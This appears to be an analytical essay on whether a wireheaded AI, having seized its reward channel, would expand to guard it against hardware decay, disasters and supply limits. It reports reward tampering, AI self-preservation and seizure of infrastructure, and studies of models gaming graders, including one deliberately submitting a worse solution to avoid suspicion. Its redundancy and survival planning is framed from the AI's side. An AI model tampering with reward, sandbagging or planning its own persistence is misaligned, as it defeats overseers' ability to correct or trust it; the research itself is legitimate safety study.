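# Natural hazards, hardware decay and long-run risks as reasons for a wireheaded AI to expand

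## What a wireheaded AI would still need to protect

An agent wireheads when it takes control of the process that delivers its reward, so that it gets maximal reward whatever happens in the world. The name goes back to a 1953 experiment in which the psychologist James Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that sent a pulse through it. The rat pulled the lever repeatedly and ignored everything else. Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 science fiction story, as Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg recount in The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021). Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later applied the word to machines that learn from rewards.

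A wireheaded AI already has all the reward it can get, but that reward depends on hardware that can break. Most of the writing on the subject is about what such an AI would do to the people who could switch it off. Even if people posed no threat, worn-out parts, radiation, asteroid impacts, eruptions, the ageing Sun, the exhaustion of energy or rival civilizations might give the AI a reason to spread, purely to keep the reward coming. This would be defensive expansion, which means going to new places or taking more resources to protect what one already has.

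### Reward and the parts that carry it

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and receives observations of its surroundings and a number called the reward. It learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. In The Conversation, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter give the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera reads. The designers hope that the agent will improve the world to raise the number.

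The agent's past rewards fit two explanations equally well. Reward may follow the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. A capable agent can find out which by placing a piece of paper with a different number between the two. The reward then matches the paper. The agent now knows that a "1" written on paper brings as much reward as a perfect world, and the paper is much easier to arrange. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the general argument that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can always conclude that what mattered was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

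The reward channel is the set of physical parts through which the agent receives its reward: the camera, the wire behind it, the memory cell that holds the number, the processor that reads the cell and the power supply that runs them all. Wireheading means taking over this channel, so it is narrower than cheating in general. Suppose a kitchen robot earns reward for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, and pours the fluid down the sink. Moynihan and Sandberg call that wireheading too, but the robot's meter works properly and measures what its designers built it to measure. The robot would be wireheading in the narrower sense if it rewired the meter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates such "gaming" of the reward from tampering, in which the agent interferes with the reward process itself. *Does Self-Evaluation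 Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same division and treats wireheading as the part of reward hacking in which an agent manipulates the measurement.

From here on, "the AI" means one that has permanently wireheaded itself. It still reasons well, and it wants its maximum reward to continue for as long as possible.

Wireheaded rats are a poor guide here, because their craving crowded out everything else, including eating in a 1971 study, and a machine need not be built that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by The Next Web, conjectures that a wireheaded AI might put all its ingenuity into "reducing the risk of future disruption" of its reward. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that setting a memory cell to its maximum would not be enough, because the agent would foresee that the cell might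 hold a different value tomorrow, or that someone might turn the computer off. To keep the cell at its maximum, the agent would have to keep the computer secure.

Cohen suggests that no level of security may be enough for an agent that maximizes reward. If it can cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it will do so, because its instruction includes no penalty for effort. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI built to make just ten paperclips. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, once the AI has made them it still has something more useful to do than stop, because it can always become a little more certain that there are ten. Cohen and Hutter also claim that more energy can always make the camera safer. That depends on the physical world as well as the agent, so it could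 be false even if everything above is right.

### Why the reward-seeking agent becomes a survival agent

Ring and Orseau made the argument more precise in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical ideal with unlimited computing power. It weighs every program that might be generating its observations, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. For the reinforcement-learning version, utility at each step is the reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent counts the rewards of the next m steps equally and ignores later ones.

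The agent first gets a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets it rewrite its inputs before they arrive. The world produces an observation, the box applies a function written by the agent, and the agent sees only the result. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 forever.

When would it do so? Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that it has such a box, and let r be the reward it expects to earn without using one. Trying the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because even in the best case the agent earns r if the box exists and a full 1 if it doesn't. Comparing the two, the agent will use the box at the latest when

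P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that expects honest work to earn half of the full reward switches to the box once it is two-thirds confident in it. An agent that expects 0.9 of the full reward switches at about 91% confidence. Doing well at the intended task delays the switch, but enough confidence in the box will still cause it as long as honest work earns less than the full reward.

Ring and Orseau compare this reward-seeking agent with three others, which seek a goal in the world, correct predictions and knowledge, respectively. Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the delusion box. To exploit the box, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations with invented ones, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeker needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can keep observing the world and reasoning about it while its reward stays at 1.

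Up to this point the agent is immortal, so it does not need to protect itself. In the second stage, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They then define a "survival agent" that ignores reward. Its utility is 1 at each step where its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise.

The central result says that the optimal reward-seeking agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. It holds for a special case with two conditions:

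- The program can only ever be the original agent or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to deliver 0.
- Everything the world sends, including the true reward, can still reach the agent as plain information, so that overwriting the reward costs it no knowledge.

Under these assumptions, the optimal agent sets its box to 1, so its reward is 1 whenever its program is intact. The simpleton would get 0, so a reward of 1 also means that the program is intact. The two agents therefore have the same utility at every step. Since they also look equally far ahead, the same course of action is best for both.

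Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they distinguish from theorems with proofs, although they supply proofs where they can. An "optimal" agent is one that already knows its environment completely. They think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, and they think real reward-seeking agents would too "under reasonable circumstances", but they prove neither.

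The model also leaves out most of the hazards a real machine would face. An infinitely fast device outside the world runs the agent's program, so processors never wear out and the power never fails. The world also cannot affect the code inside the delusion box. The only thing that can go wrong is a change to the agent's code. A physical reward channel can fail in more ways, which if anything strengthens the case for self-protection, but this inference goes beyond the result.

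The simpleton is also an important assumption. It is the only alternative to the original program, so any change means zero reward. If some altered or rebuilt version could also keep the reward at 1, the survival agent would still resist the change because it values its exact original code, but the reward-seeker would have no reason to object. This matters for expansion because the model has one agent in one place, which leaves open whether reward arriving at a distant copy counts for anything. If it does, a copy is as good as the original; otherwise, a copy is useful only as a guard or as a backup for restoring the original after an accident.

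Ring and Orseau give three examples of how an agent could reach a safe state: hiding, eliminating threats, and negotiating with the environment. Spreading out is not among them. The examples concern a goal-seeking agent, which might look for somewhere safe before it uses its delusion box, but they suit a wireheaded AI at least as well. It could hide in a deep shelter or eliminate a threat by deflecting an asteroid. Negotiation would not help against an asteroid, but it might help with another civilization.

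One of their smaller results even suggests that a survival agent might not expand. In some environments, the agent stops exploring for good. If it believes strongly enough that an action leads to the deletion of its program, even for a single step, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed. An agent that cares only about survival can therefore be too cautious for its own good, and might refuse to launch copies of itself into places it has never been.

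### Whether an AI would end up in this state

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that tampering with the reward is the best available policy for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously. When an AI acts in the real world, its reward is a value in the memory of some computer that the AI could affect, although textbook theory puts the source of reward outside the agent's environment. An AI that understood its own training would notice that every past success involved writing a high number to that location. It could then write the number itself, and so get high reward on every future task and also whenever it had no task. They compare the AI to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub, then realizes once grown that it can just take the fish.

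Bengio and colleagues, citing Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, write that under "mild assumptions" the policy with the highest long-term expected reward is one in which the AI tampers with its reward. They add that the AI would need to keep its electricity flowing and its parts replaced, and that it might seek control over much of human society and its infrastructure to make sure of this. The result identifies the best-scoring policy but doesn't show that training would produce an AI that follows it. Bengio and colleagues claim only that this is plausible, given enough intelligence and opportunity.

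Tomasik (2014) points out that an AI might not wirehead if it cares about the state of the outside world, as it understands that world, rather than about a signal. Such an AI would judge a plan to rewrite its reward by its current goals, see that faking the signal would stop it from pursuing them, and leave the signal alone. Tomasik calls the argument speculative and is unsure of the conclusion. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest that a reinforcement-learning agent that hijacks its reward may not model itself, in which case it could neither protect its hardware nor improve it. They had the agents of 2012 in mind.

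Both objections make a wireheaded AI less likely, but they have little bearing on what one would do if it existed, at least if we stipulate that it reasons well. An AI that knows its reward depends on a particular memory cell in a particular machine already has the self-knowledge that Muehlhauser and Helm found missing. And once the takeover is complete, Tomasik's argument supports continued wireheading. If the AI's present goal is a high number in that cell, judging every proposed change by that goal would keep the goal in place.

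Research on current systems bears on only part of this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of the same model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then checked whether their behaviour changed to match. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty to finish a coding task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew a great deal during training.

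They also collect evidence from other companies' models. Anthropic documented a case in which its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested on hard problems tried to find the answer instead of working it out.

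All of this concerns pleasing or fooling a grader. Højmark and colleagues mention seizing the reward process outright only as the limiting case. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that values reward as an end in itself from one that seeks the grader's approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Only the first kind would have any reason to wirehead and then protect the result.

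The closest thing to actual wireheading is very small in scale. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), simple agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could relieve their own simulated needs directly. They did so in both tasks tested and left the task itself unsolved, although solving it was the better policy at every setting checked. The total reward available from the needs signal had a strict upper limit, so capping a reward does not by itself prevent this behavior. However, a modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to make the agents return to the task. The wireheaded AI remains hypothetical, since none of these systems, large or small, took permanent control of its reward and then defended it.

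### Three assumptions

The question of natural hazards comes up in a clean form only if three things are true of this AI.

Assuming that humans no longer threaten a wireheaded AI is a large concession, because the usual argument for a takeover rests mostly on that threat. Cohen expects a takeover because an agent that did anything less, and looked dangerous, would get shut off. When the interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that an agent might seal itself in and show its camera pieces of paper, Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" A comet would still be a threat without humans, but it is much less obvious that this threat alone calls for anything on the scale of a takeover.

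The case for expansion also assumes that the AI cares about the far future. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as the argument predicts, and *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons among the features that make large infrastructure investments less worthwhile. Suppose a catastrophe strikes on average once in a hundred million years. If Ring and Orseau's m, the agent's horizon, amounts to one year, the chance that the catastrophe falls within it is about one in a hundred million, and any defence that takes more than a year to build is worthless to the agent, however good it is. The case for expansion needs something more like an m of a billion years, over which the agent should expect about ten such catastrophes and ten thousand years is a short time to spend building a defence.

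Finally, a wireheaded AI would need to keep its goal from changing. A system that runs for millions of years will replace its parts, and probably its software, many times, and each replacement could accidentally change the goal. Tomasik expects advanced AIs to protect their goals with error correction, much as engineers protect stored data. That seems like the right aim, but it is far from certain that error correction can work for that long across copies that may be out of contact with one another. An AI with doubts about this would have a reason to keep the number of copies small.

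### Hazard rates and shared dangers

Hazard rates make it possible to compare dangers as different as a failing memory chip and an asteroid. A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a given thing fails or is destroyed. If a site that houses the reward channel has a 1% chance of destruction each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

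The obvious remedy is redundancy, which means keeping more copies or parts than are needed so that the system survives the loss of some. Say the AI builds three such sites and replaces any lost one at the end of each year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. On average, it would take about a million years for that to happen.

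A common-mode failure is a single event that would take out all three sites together, such as an impact that devastates the region they share or a fault in the software that every copy runs. If the chance of such an event is one in ten thousand each year, the yearly risk of total loss rises from one in a million to about 101 in a million, and the expected time until total loss falls from a million years to less than ten thousand. A fourth site next to the others hardly helps, because it cuts the independent part of the risk from one in a million to one in a hundred million but leaves the shared part unchanged.

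Reducing the shared part of the risk takes different measures. The AI can harden every site so that the event no longer destroys it, or remove the fault that the copies have in common. It can also disperse the copies so widely that one event cannot reach them all. Dispersal does not protect against a software fault, however, because every copy contains it.

How far a wireheaded AI would have to spread depends on the reach of the worst event it cannot prevent or shut out. If one deep, well-supplied shelter can withstand everything likely to happen within the AI's time horizon, the AI needs only that guarded site and can leave the rest of the world alone. If some events could disable any single site but none could disable every site on Earth at once, it needs copies across the planet. If something could disable them all at once, it needs copies in space, either elsewhere in the solar system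 or around other stars.

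## Failing components and corrupted data

The first hazard a wireheaded AI would face is the failure of its own parts. In a large computer, something breaks almost every day. The damage is usually small, because a dead disk loses only the data it held, which can be restored from a spare copy in the next room. Parts that keep running but give wrong results are more dangerous, and so are faults that many copies share.

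### How parts wear out

Electric current slowly damages chips, even though they have no moving parts. In electromigration, the electrons flowing through a chip's thin metal wires push metal atoms along with them. Over years, this can open a gap in one place and pile up enough metal in another to touch the neighbouring wire.

Transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, also age. A voltage held across a transistor for a long time, especially in heat, raises the voltage needed to switch it on (bias temperature instability). Fast electrons can also lodge in its insulating layer (hot carrier injection). Both effects tend to slow the transistor. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, note that designers give chips margins of voltage and speed to allow for ageing. A chip can therefore age for years with no visible effect and start making errors only when those margins run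 out.

Flash memory holds each bit as a trapped electric charge, which leaks away. Rewriting the cell renews the charge but wears down the insulation that traps it. So even a single memory cell holding the AI's maximum reward would need upkeep. Hard disks also wear mechanically, since their platters spin and their reading heads move just above the surface. Evans (2026), in *A sample of over 5,000 drives reveals one problem with new HDDs*, reports that mechanical unreliability was the main problem in one storage company's data.

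### How often they fail

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published failure figures for its disks for more than 13 years. Doyle (2026), in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, counts 1,498 failures among 354,415 disks between April and June 2026, an annualized rate of 1.73%. That is the company's highest quarterly rate in quite a while. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.36% (Backblaze, 2026).

Age explains some of the difference in failure rates between models. One 12-terabyte model with an average age of seven years failed at 7.63% a year, while a 22-terabyte model about a year and a half old failed at 0.55%. But the oldest disks in the fleet, which were more than nine years old, failed at only 2.46%, and one model barely a year old reached 3.3%. Tom's Hardware's *Peer-reviewed study of 443,000 Backblaze hard drives ranks HGST most reliable* describes an analysis of 1.66 million drive-years in which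 Seagate and Toshiba disks failed at roughly twice the rate of those from WD and HGST. For a mixed fleet with regular replacement, 1.5% a year is a reasonable round estimate.

The computers that train AI models break down far more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, it recorded 466 failures in 54 days, 78% of them from hardware, according to a summary in *AIReSim* (2026). That is about one failure every 2.8 hours on some 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a single server would cause one about every 14 months. Hardware again accounted for 78% of interruptions. GPU memory faults had become the leading cause, at 23%, after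 engineers reduced the GPU computation faults that had been the most common. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes.

IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Over a year that compounds to between 22% and 46%, many times the annual failure rate for disks.

Most of these interruptions would matter little to a wireheaded AI. In an ordinary training run, thousands of GPUs have to work in sync, so one failure stops them all. An AI that only has to keep its reward at the maximum and maintain its hardware could presumably run on far fewer chips. It could also survive a stoppage. An agent that adds up its reward step by step, as Ring and Orseau's does, loses only ten minutes of reward in a ten-minute outage. But the AI could not recover from losing every copy of its program, or everything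 that could run one.

### Chips that give wrong answers

A chip that gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error is much harder to find than a dead one. Engineers call the result silent data corruption, and Google and Meta both began to notice it in their data centres around 2016. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres are defective despite having passed the manufacturer's tests. The industry expects 500 at most. Around 1,000 of the 5,000 silently give wrong answers. Meta (2025) reports the same rate, about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for flipped bits from causes such as cosmic rays.

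Defective processors give correct outputs most of the time. In Google's tests, the median bad processor gave about 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days. Short tests therefore miss most of them. For one widely used type of server, a few days of testing after installation caught only 12% of the machines that eventually proved defective.

Vavelidou and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, have shown why these faults are so hard to detect. Their tool makes a processor execute the same instruction twice with the same inputs and compares the results. A defective processor may give different results because the error can depend on what the chip was doing just before. They ran the tool on more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective. It detected errors on 100, and its checks found 39% more bad servers than a check of each program's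 final output did. Only one of the servers they analysed made its error when it ran a single instruction by itself. The others did so only during longer sequences, in some cases a whole program.

The role of wear is less clear. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A quarter showed the fault in testing before deployment, but 40% first showed it after about a year of use, and the errors then typically became more frequent. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Mitra and colleagues instead blame manufacturing defects, including weak spots that fail early, because they usually see the errors long before a chip's expected end of life.

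Whether wear causes some of the errors makes a modest difference to a company that replaces its chips every few years, but a large one to an AI planning over millions of years. If defects cause all of the errors, the AI could run new chips for a year and keep the ones that pass. If wear also causes some, any chip may start giving wrong answers at some point, and the AI would have to keep checking all of them. Twenty-three GPUs are too few to settle this, but the AI would be rash to assume that it can trust a chip indefinitely because it works today.

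### From error-correcting codes to replacement

Error-correcting codes are the first defence against corrupted data. A simple code adds three check bits to four bits of data, each recording whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If any one of the seven bits flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the memory can flip it back. Server memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. This works whether a leaking cell or a stray particle flipped the bit. It does not help with bad arithmetic, because a wrong sum gets valid check bits when the processor stores it. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between their GPUs' counts of memory errors and the silent faults.

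A checksum is a short number calculated from a whole file. If a later calculation gives a different number, something has changed, although the checksum alone can't restore the original. Such changes happen even in professional systems. *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2008) describes a test in which the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes (97 million gigabytes) to its own storage and checked the files over six months. About 192 million bytes had changed with no error reported, and two-thirds of them were still wrong on a second reading.

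To repair the damage, the AI needs an undamaged copy, so it has to check its copies before all of them are damaged. Rosenthal also cites a study of 1.5 million disks that used data from the storage company NetApp. It found more than 400,000 silent corruptions in 41 months, and over 30,000 of them were discovered only while a system was rebuilding data after another failure, when it needed the corrupted data for the recovery. Altman and Landau (2024), in *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies*, ran hundreds of thousands of simulations of document collections and found that, without regular checks and repair, no reasonable number of copies prevented significant losses over a long period.

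If two copies of the data disagree, a system can't tell which is right, but with three it can go with the majority. Similarly, three processors can do the same calculation, and the system accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If one chip in a thousand is defective, the chance that two or more of any three are defective is about three in a million, and even then two would have to make the same mistake at the same time for the system to accept a wrong answer. Mitra and colleagues point out that such schemes use a lot of energy, time and chip area, which is why ordinary data centres seldom use them. Meta describes a less demanding version that repeats randomly chosen steps of a training run on "shadow" machines and investigates any mismatch. Needing more resources might not deter an AI that, as Cohen argues, isn't penalized for effort. Voting still wouldn't protect against a flaw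 in the chip's design, since three chips of the same design could give the same wrong answer.

Finally, the AI has to replace the failed part quickly. Salpekar and colleagues found that with 100,000 GPUs, restarting the whole job after each failure takes ten minutes out of every 18, leaving only 44% of the time for useful work. They divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that only the group with the failure has to restart while the others keep working. This raised the useful share to 80%. Fast replacement requires a stock of spare parts and, over long periods, an industry to make them.

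### Two copies and one fire

A standard formula for two mirrored disks, which hold the same data, shows the value of quick repair. In it, MTTF (mean time to failure) is the average time a disk lasts, and R is the time it takes to replace a failed disk and copy the data back.

With two disks running, the first failure comes after MTTF / 2 on average. The data is now on one disk, and the chance that this disk also fails before the repair is complete is about R / MTTF. So on average it takes MTTF / R such episodes before one of them ends in loss. Multiplying the two gives

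mean time to loss ≈ MTTF² / (2R).

A component with a failure rate of 1.5% a year has a mean time to failure of about 67 years. A mirrored pair of these components would have a mean time to data loss of about 811,000 years if repairs take one day, or 27,000 years if they take 30 days. If the components failed at 3% a month, in the middle of IBM's range, the mean time to data loss with one-day repairs would be about 1,400 years.

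Now suppose that both disks stand in the same building, and that a fire or flood destroys everything in it once in 1,000 years on average. Adding the two hazard rates, 1 in 811,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, gives a mean time to loss of about 999 years, almost entirely because of the fire or flood risk. Disks that lasted ten times as long would raise the mean time to loss from independent failures to 81 million years, but the overall figure by only about one year. Adding a third disk in the same building instead would raise the mean time to loss from independent failures to about 13 billion years, but the same fire or flood would destroy all three disks.

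### What the formula leaves out

Rosenthal thinks that calculations of this kind are nearly useless for deciding whether data will survive. His example target is to keep a petabyte for a century with a 50% chance that every bit survives intact. If bits flip independently at a constant rate, each bit needs a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. No experiment could confirm that a system is this reliable, because watching a thousand such petabytes for a year would reveal only about five flipped bits. The CERN results imply a half-life of at most 200 million years, which is more than a billion times too short.

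A wireheaded AI could face a stricter version of this target. The model that Salpekar and colleagues describe has two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained network, which take up four terabytes at two bytes each. To have an even chance of keeping every bit intact for a million years, the AI would need storage with a bit half-life 40 times longer than Rosenthal's. A neural network can tolerate some flipped bits, so the AI wouldn't need to preserve every bit, but errors would accumulate if it kept copying from damaged copies.

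Rosenthal's main complaint is that the models assume disks fail independently and software has no bugs. Every study he cites of real failures found that they were strongly correlated, and every study of storage software found bugs that could destroy data. The models also ignore operator error, sabotage and attack. His later article *Keeping Bits Safe* adds that copies contribute little unless someone regularly checks them, that checking costs money, and that the extra cost makes the whole effort more likely to fail for lack of funds. So the formulas give only a minimum for the expected loss, and the true figure is higher by an unknown amount.

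He also distrusts the averages. Sun Microsystems advertised a storage system with a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years. That claim would still be true if three out of ten such systems lost data in their first year, as long as the other seven lasted long enough. An AI with only one reward to protect should care more about the chance of an early loss than the average time to loss.

With no humans left to threaten it, the AI would not have to worry about saboteurs or budget cuts, but it would be its own operator and could make an operator's mistakes. Some of those mistakes would spread between mirrored sites. If a faulty program overwrote the record at one site, the other would soon copy the error. Blum and Beyer (2018), in *Achieving Digital Permanence*, recommend remote copies to protect against disasters such as an asteroid hitting a data centre, but for gradual corruption they recommend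 restoring an earlier snapshot and adjusting it by hand.

Bugs are a harder problem. Rosenthal recommends guarding against shared faults by keeping copies on different kinds of system, and the AI could easily use disks and processors of several designs. Applying the same remedy to its own program would require several independently written versions of the AI, which would be less likely to share a bug but might have different goals. An AI that wanted to keep its goal unchanged would probably prefer identical copies, even though they would all have the same bugs.

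Altman and Landau are more hopeful than Rosenthal about correlated failures. Their simulations include shocks that destroy up to three sites at once, and enough checking and repair still protected the collection. But sites in their model fail independently except where the modeller has put in a shock, so the results don't cover a shared fault that nobody thought of.

### When the reward stays full and the protection decays

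An ordinary reward-seeking agent gets a rough warning when something goes wrong, because its reward usually drops. A wireheaded AI has removed this warning, since its reward stays at 1 whether its backups are sound or ruined, until the reward channel itself fails. It has to check its defences with separate monitors, which run on hardware that can fail in all the ways already described.

If one disk in the mirrored pair dies and the monitor keeps reporting two healthy disks, the dead disk isn't repaired and the data lasts only until the second disk fails. The mean time to data loss is then 1.5 × MTTF, or 100 years, compared with 811,000 years under prompt repair. Even a yearly inspection that always found the dead disk would raise the figure to only about 4,400 years, because the fault would go unnoticed for six months on average.

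Real systems produce this kind of false reassurance. ByteDance's faulty GPUs showed the same temperatures, clock speeds and status register readings as healthy ones, and only checking their results revealed the fault. Meta writes that silent corruption can create an "illusion of progress" in a training run, which seems to go well for weeks while the model fails to improve. Similarly, a corrupted calculation might convince a wireheaded AI that its risk of losing its reward is zero, so that it sees no point in further maintenance.

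The AI would have no motive to deceive itself in this way, since it needs accurate information about threats to make its reward last, so the danger is that it does so by accident. It could guard against this by keeping the monitors on separate hardware from the reward channel, having each site inspect the others, and breaking things on purpose to see whether the monitors detect the faults. Salpekar and colleagues tested their own diagnostic tool this way. They injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of jobs, and the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Such tests would catch many faults in the monitors, though not an error in the program that decides what to test.

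### How far apart the copies need to be

Moving the two disks to separate sites makes the data last much longer. Suppose a fire or flood still destroys each site once in 1,000 years on average, but now strikes them independently, and rebuilding a site takes a year. The data then last about 30,000 years on average with two sites, compared with 999 years in one building. With three sites, they last about 19 million years. The sites have to be hundreds of kilometres apart so that they share no flood plain or power grid, and using hardware from different production batches would help.

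Rosenthal's objections apply to these figures too, but they don't favour going further away. A copy on Mars would have the same software bugs and chip design flaws as the original. Distance also slows down repair. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a copy there would need more than eight years to learn of a failure on Earth and send back the lost data. With an eight-year repair time, the formula gives a mirrored pair of disks less than 300 years before it loses data. Each distant outpost would therefore need its own spare disks and inspections. These local measures would provide nearly all the protection, and they work just as well on Earth. Failing parts and corrupted data give a wireheaded AI good reason to keep at least three well-separated sites on Earth, but by themselves they don't give it a reason to leave.

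## The industry needed to replace parts

Two trillion parameters fit on one large disk, so storing the AI's data at three sites on Earth would be easy. But the estimates of how long the copies would last all assume that a working replacement is ready whenever a part breaks, and supplying those replacements for thousands of years is the main difficulty. The size of the smallest system that can last therefore depends on what is needed to make repairs, and hardly at all on how much data it stores.

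### Why a stock of spares runs out

Suppose the AI needs one working processor at a time, and each lasts ten years in use. If spares never aged in storage, a million of them would last ten million years. But contacts corrode, seals leak and solder joints crack even in a part that nobody has switched on. Say each stored processor has a 1% chance of failing per year, which gives it an average shelf life of 100 years. This is only an assumption, because nobody has stored modern chips for centuries. Ignoring the few that the AI uses up, the last working spare fails after about

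T ≈ τ × (ln N + 0.58),

where N is the number of spares and τ is their average shelf life. A thousand spares last about 750 years, a million last 1,440 and a billion last 2,130. Each thousandfold increase in the stock adds only about 690 years. To get through a million years on a trillion spares, the AI would need parts with an average shelf life of about 35,000 years.

Even this estimate is generous, because the formula assumes that stored parts fail at random. If the same seal fails at about the same age in every spare, a stock of a billion spares will last little longer than a stock of ten.

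Raw materials last much longer than finished parts. A bar of copper is still copper after a million years, so the AI could stockpile metals and minerals indefinitely, but it would also need to keep the ability to turn them into parts.

### What it takes to make one chip

In an essay from the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, describes what robots might have to do to make more chips without people. They would mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build the buildings and power plants the chips need. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then remove or add material along the pattern, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers.

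Chip production takes more than 1,000 steps and about 300 materials, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Global semiconductor market shares* (2022). A large producer relies on up to 16,000 suppliers. The supply chain crosses borders 70 times and passes more than 50 choke points, where a single region has over 65% of the world market. On average, 25 countries are directly involved in producing one chip, according to a briefing covered in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, writes in *Taiwan at the Core* that Taiwan alone has more than 78% of the foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs.

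Chipmaking machines have long supply chains of their own. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for lithography machines, lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees in its *2025 Annual Report*, and it sold 535 systems that year. Chipmakers spent $135.1 billion on equipment in 2025, according to the trade association SEMI (2026), which puts the market for chip materials at $73.2 billion. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports that world chip sales reached a record $795.6 billion.

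A wireheaded AI would need almost none of this output. If each of its three sites ran 1,000 GPUs and replaced them every five years, it would use 600 a year. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size, so ten to twenty wafers a year would be enough, even if many chips were defective. A big chip factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month.

To make even ten wafers a year, the AI needs at least one working example of nearly every machine in the production chain, including a whole lithography machine, and the means to replace each of them. The size of its industry would therefore depend mostly on how many different things it has to make, and much less on how many of each.

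### Industrial closure and the lunar factory

Industrial closure is the share of an industrial system's parts and materials that it can make without outside supply. The world economy has complete closure, because nobody outside it supplies anything. The minimum size of a system with complete closure is much harder to determine.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), presents the results. A 100-ton "seed" would land and unfold into a disk 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into elements, and other machines would make parts and assemble them. The factory would use about 1.7 megawatts of power and produce 100 tons of its own components in a year, enough for one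 copy. A complete description would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. The group offered the design as a proof of principle and called its numbers crude estimates.

To copy itself, the factory would have to be able to make every kind of part it contains, and make enough of each fast enough. For upkeep alone, it would still have to be able to make every kind of part, but it could make fewer of them, more slowly. If the parts last ten years on average, the factory needs to replace about ten tons a year, a tenth of its planned output.

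The study group also explained why this need not go on forever. Making a part takes a machine, which may contain new kinds of part, which may take further machines. If each kind of part adds k new kinds on average, a system that starts with N kinds ends up with

N + kN + k²N + … = N / (1 − k),

as long as k is less than 1. A machine with 1,000 kinds of part would then need an industry that makes 2,000 kinds if k is 0.5, or 100,000 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers can lower k by using the same few parts over and over.

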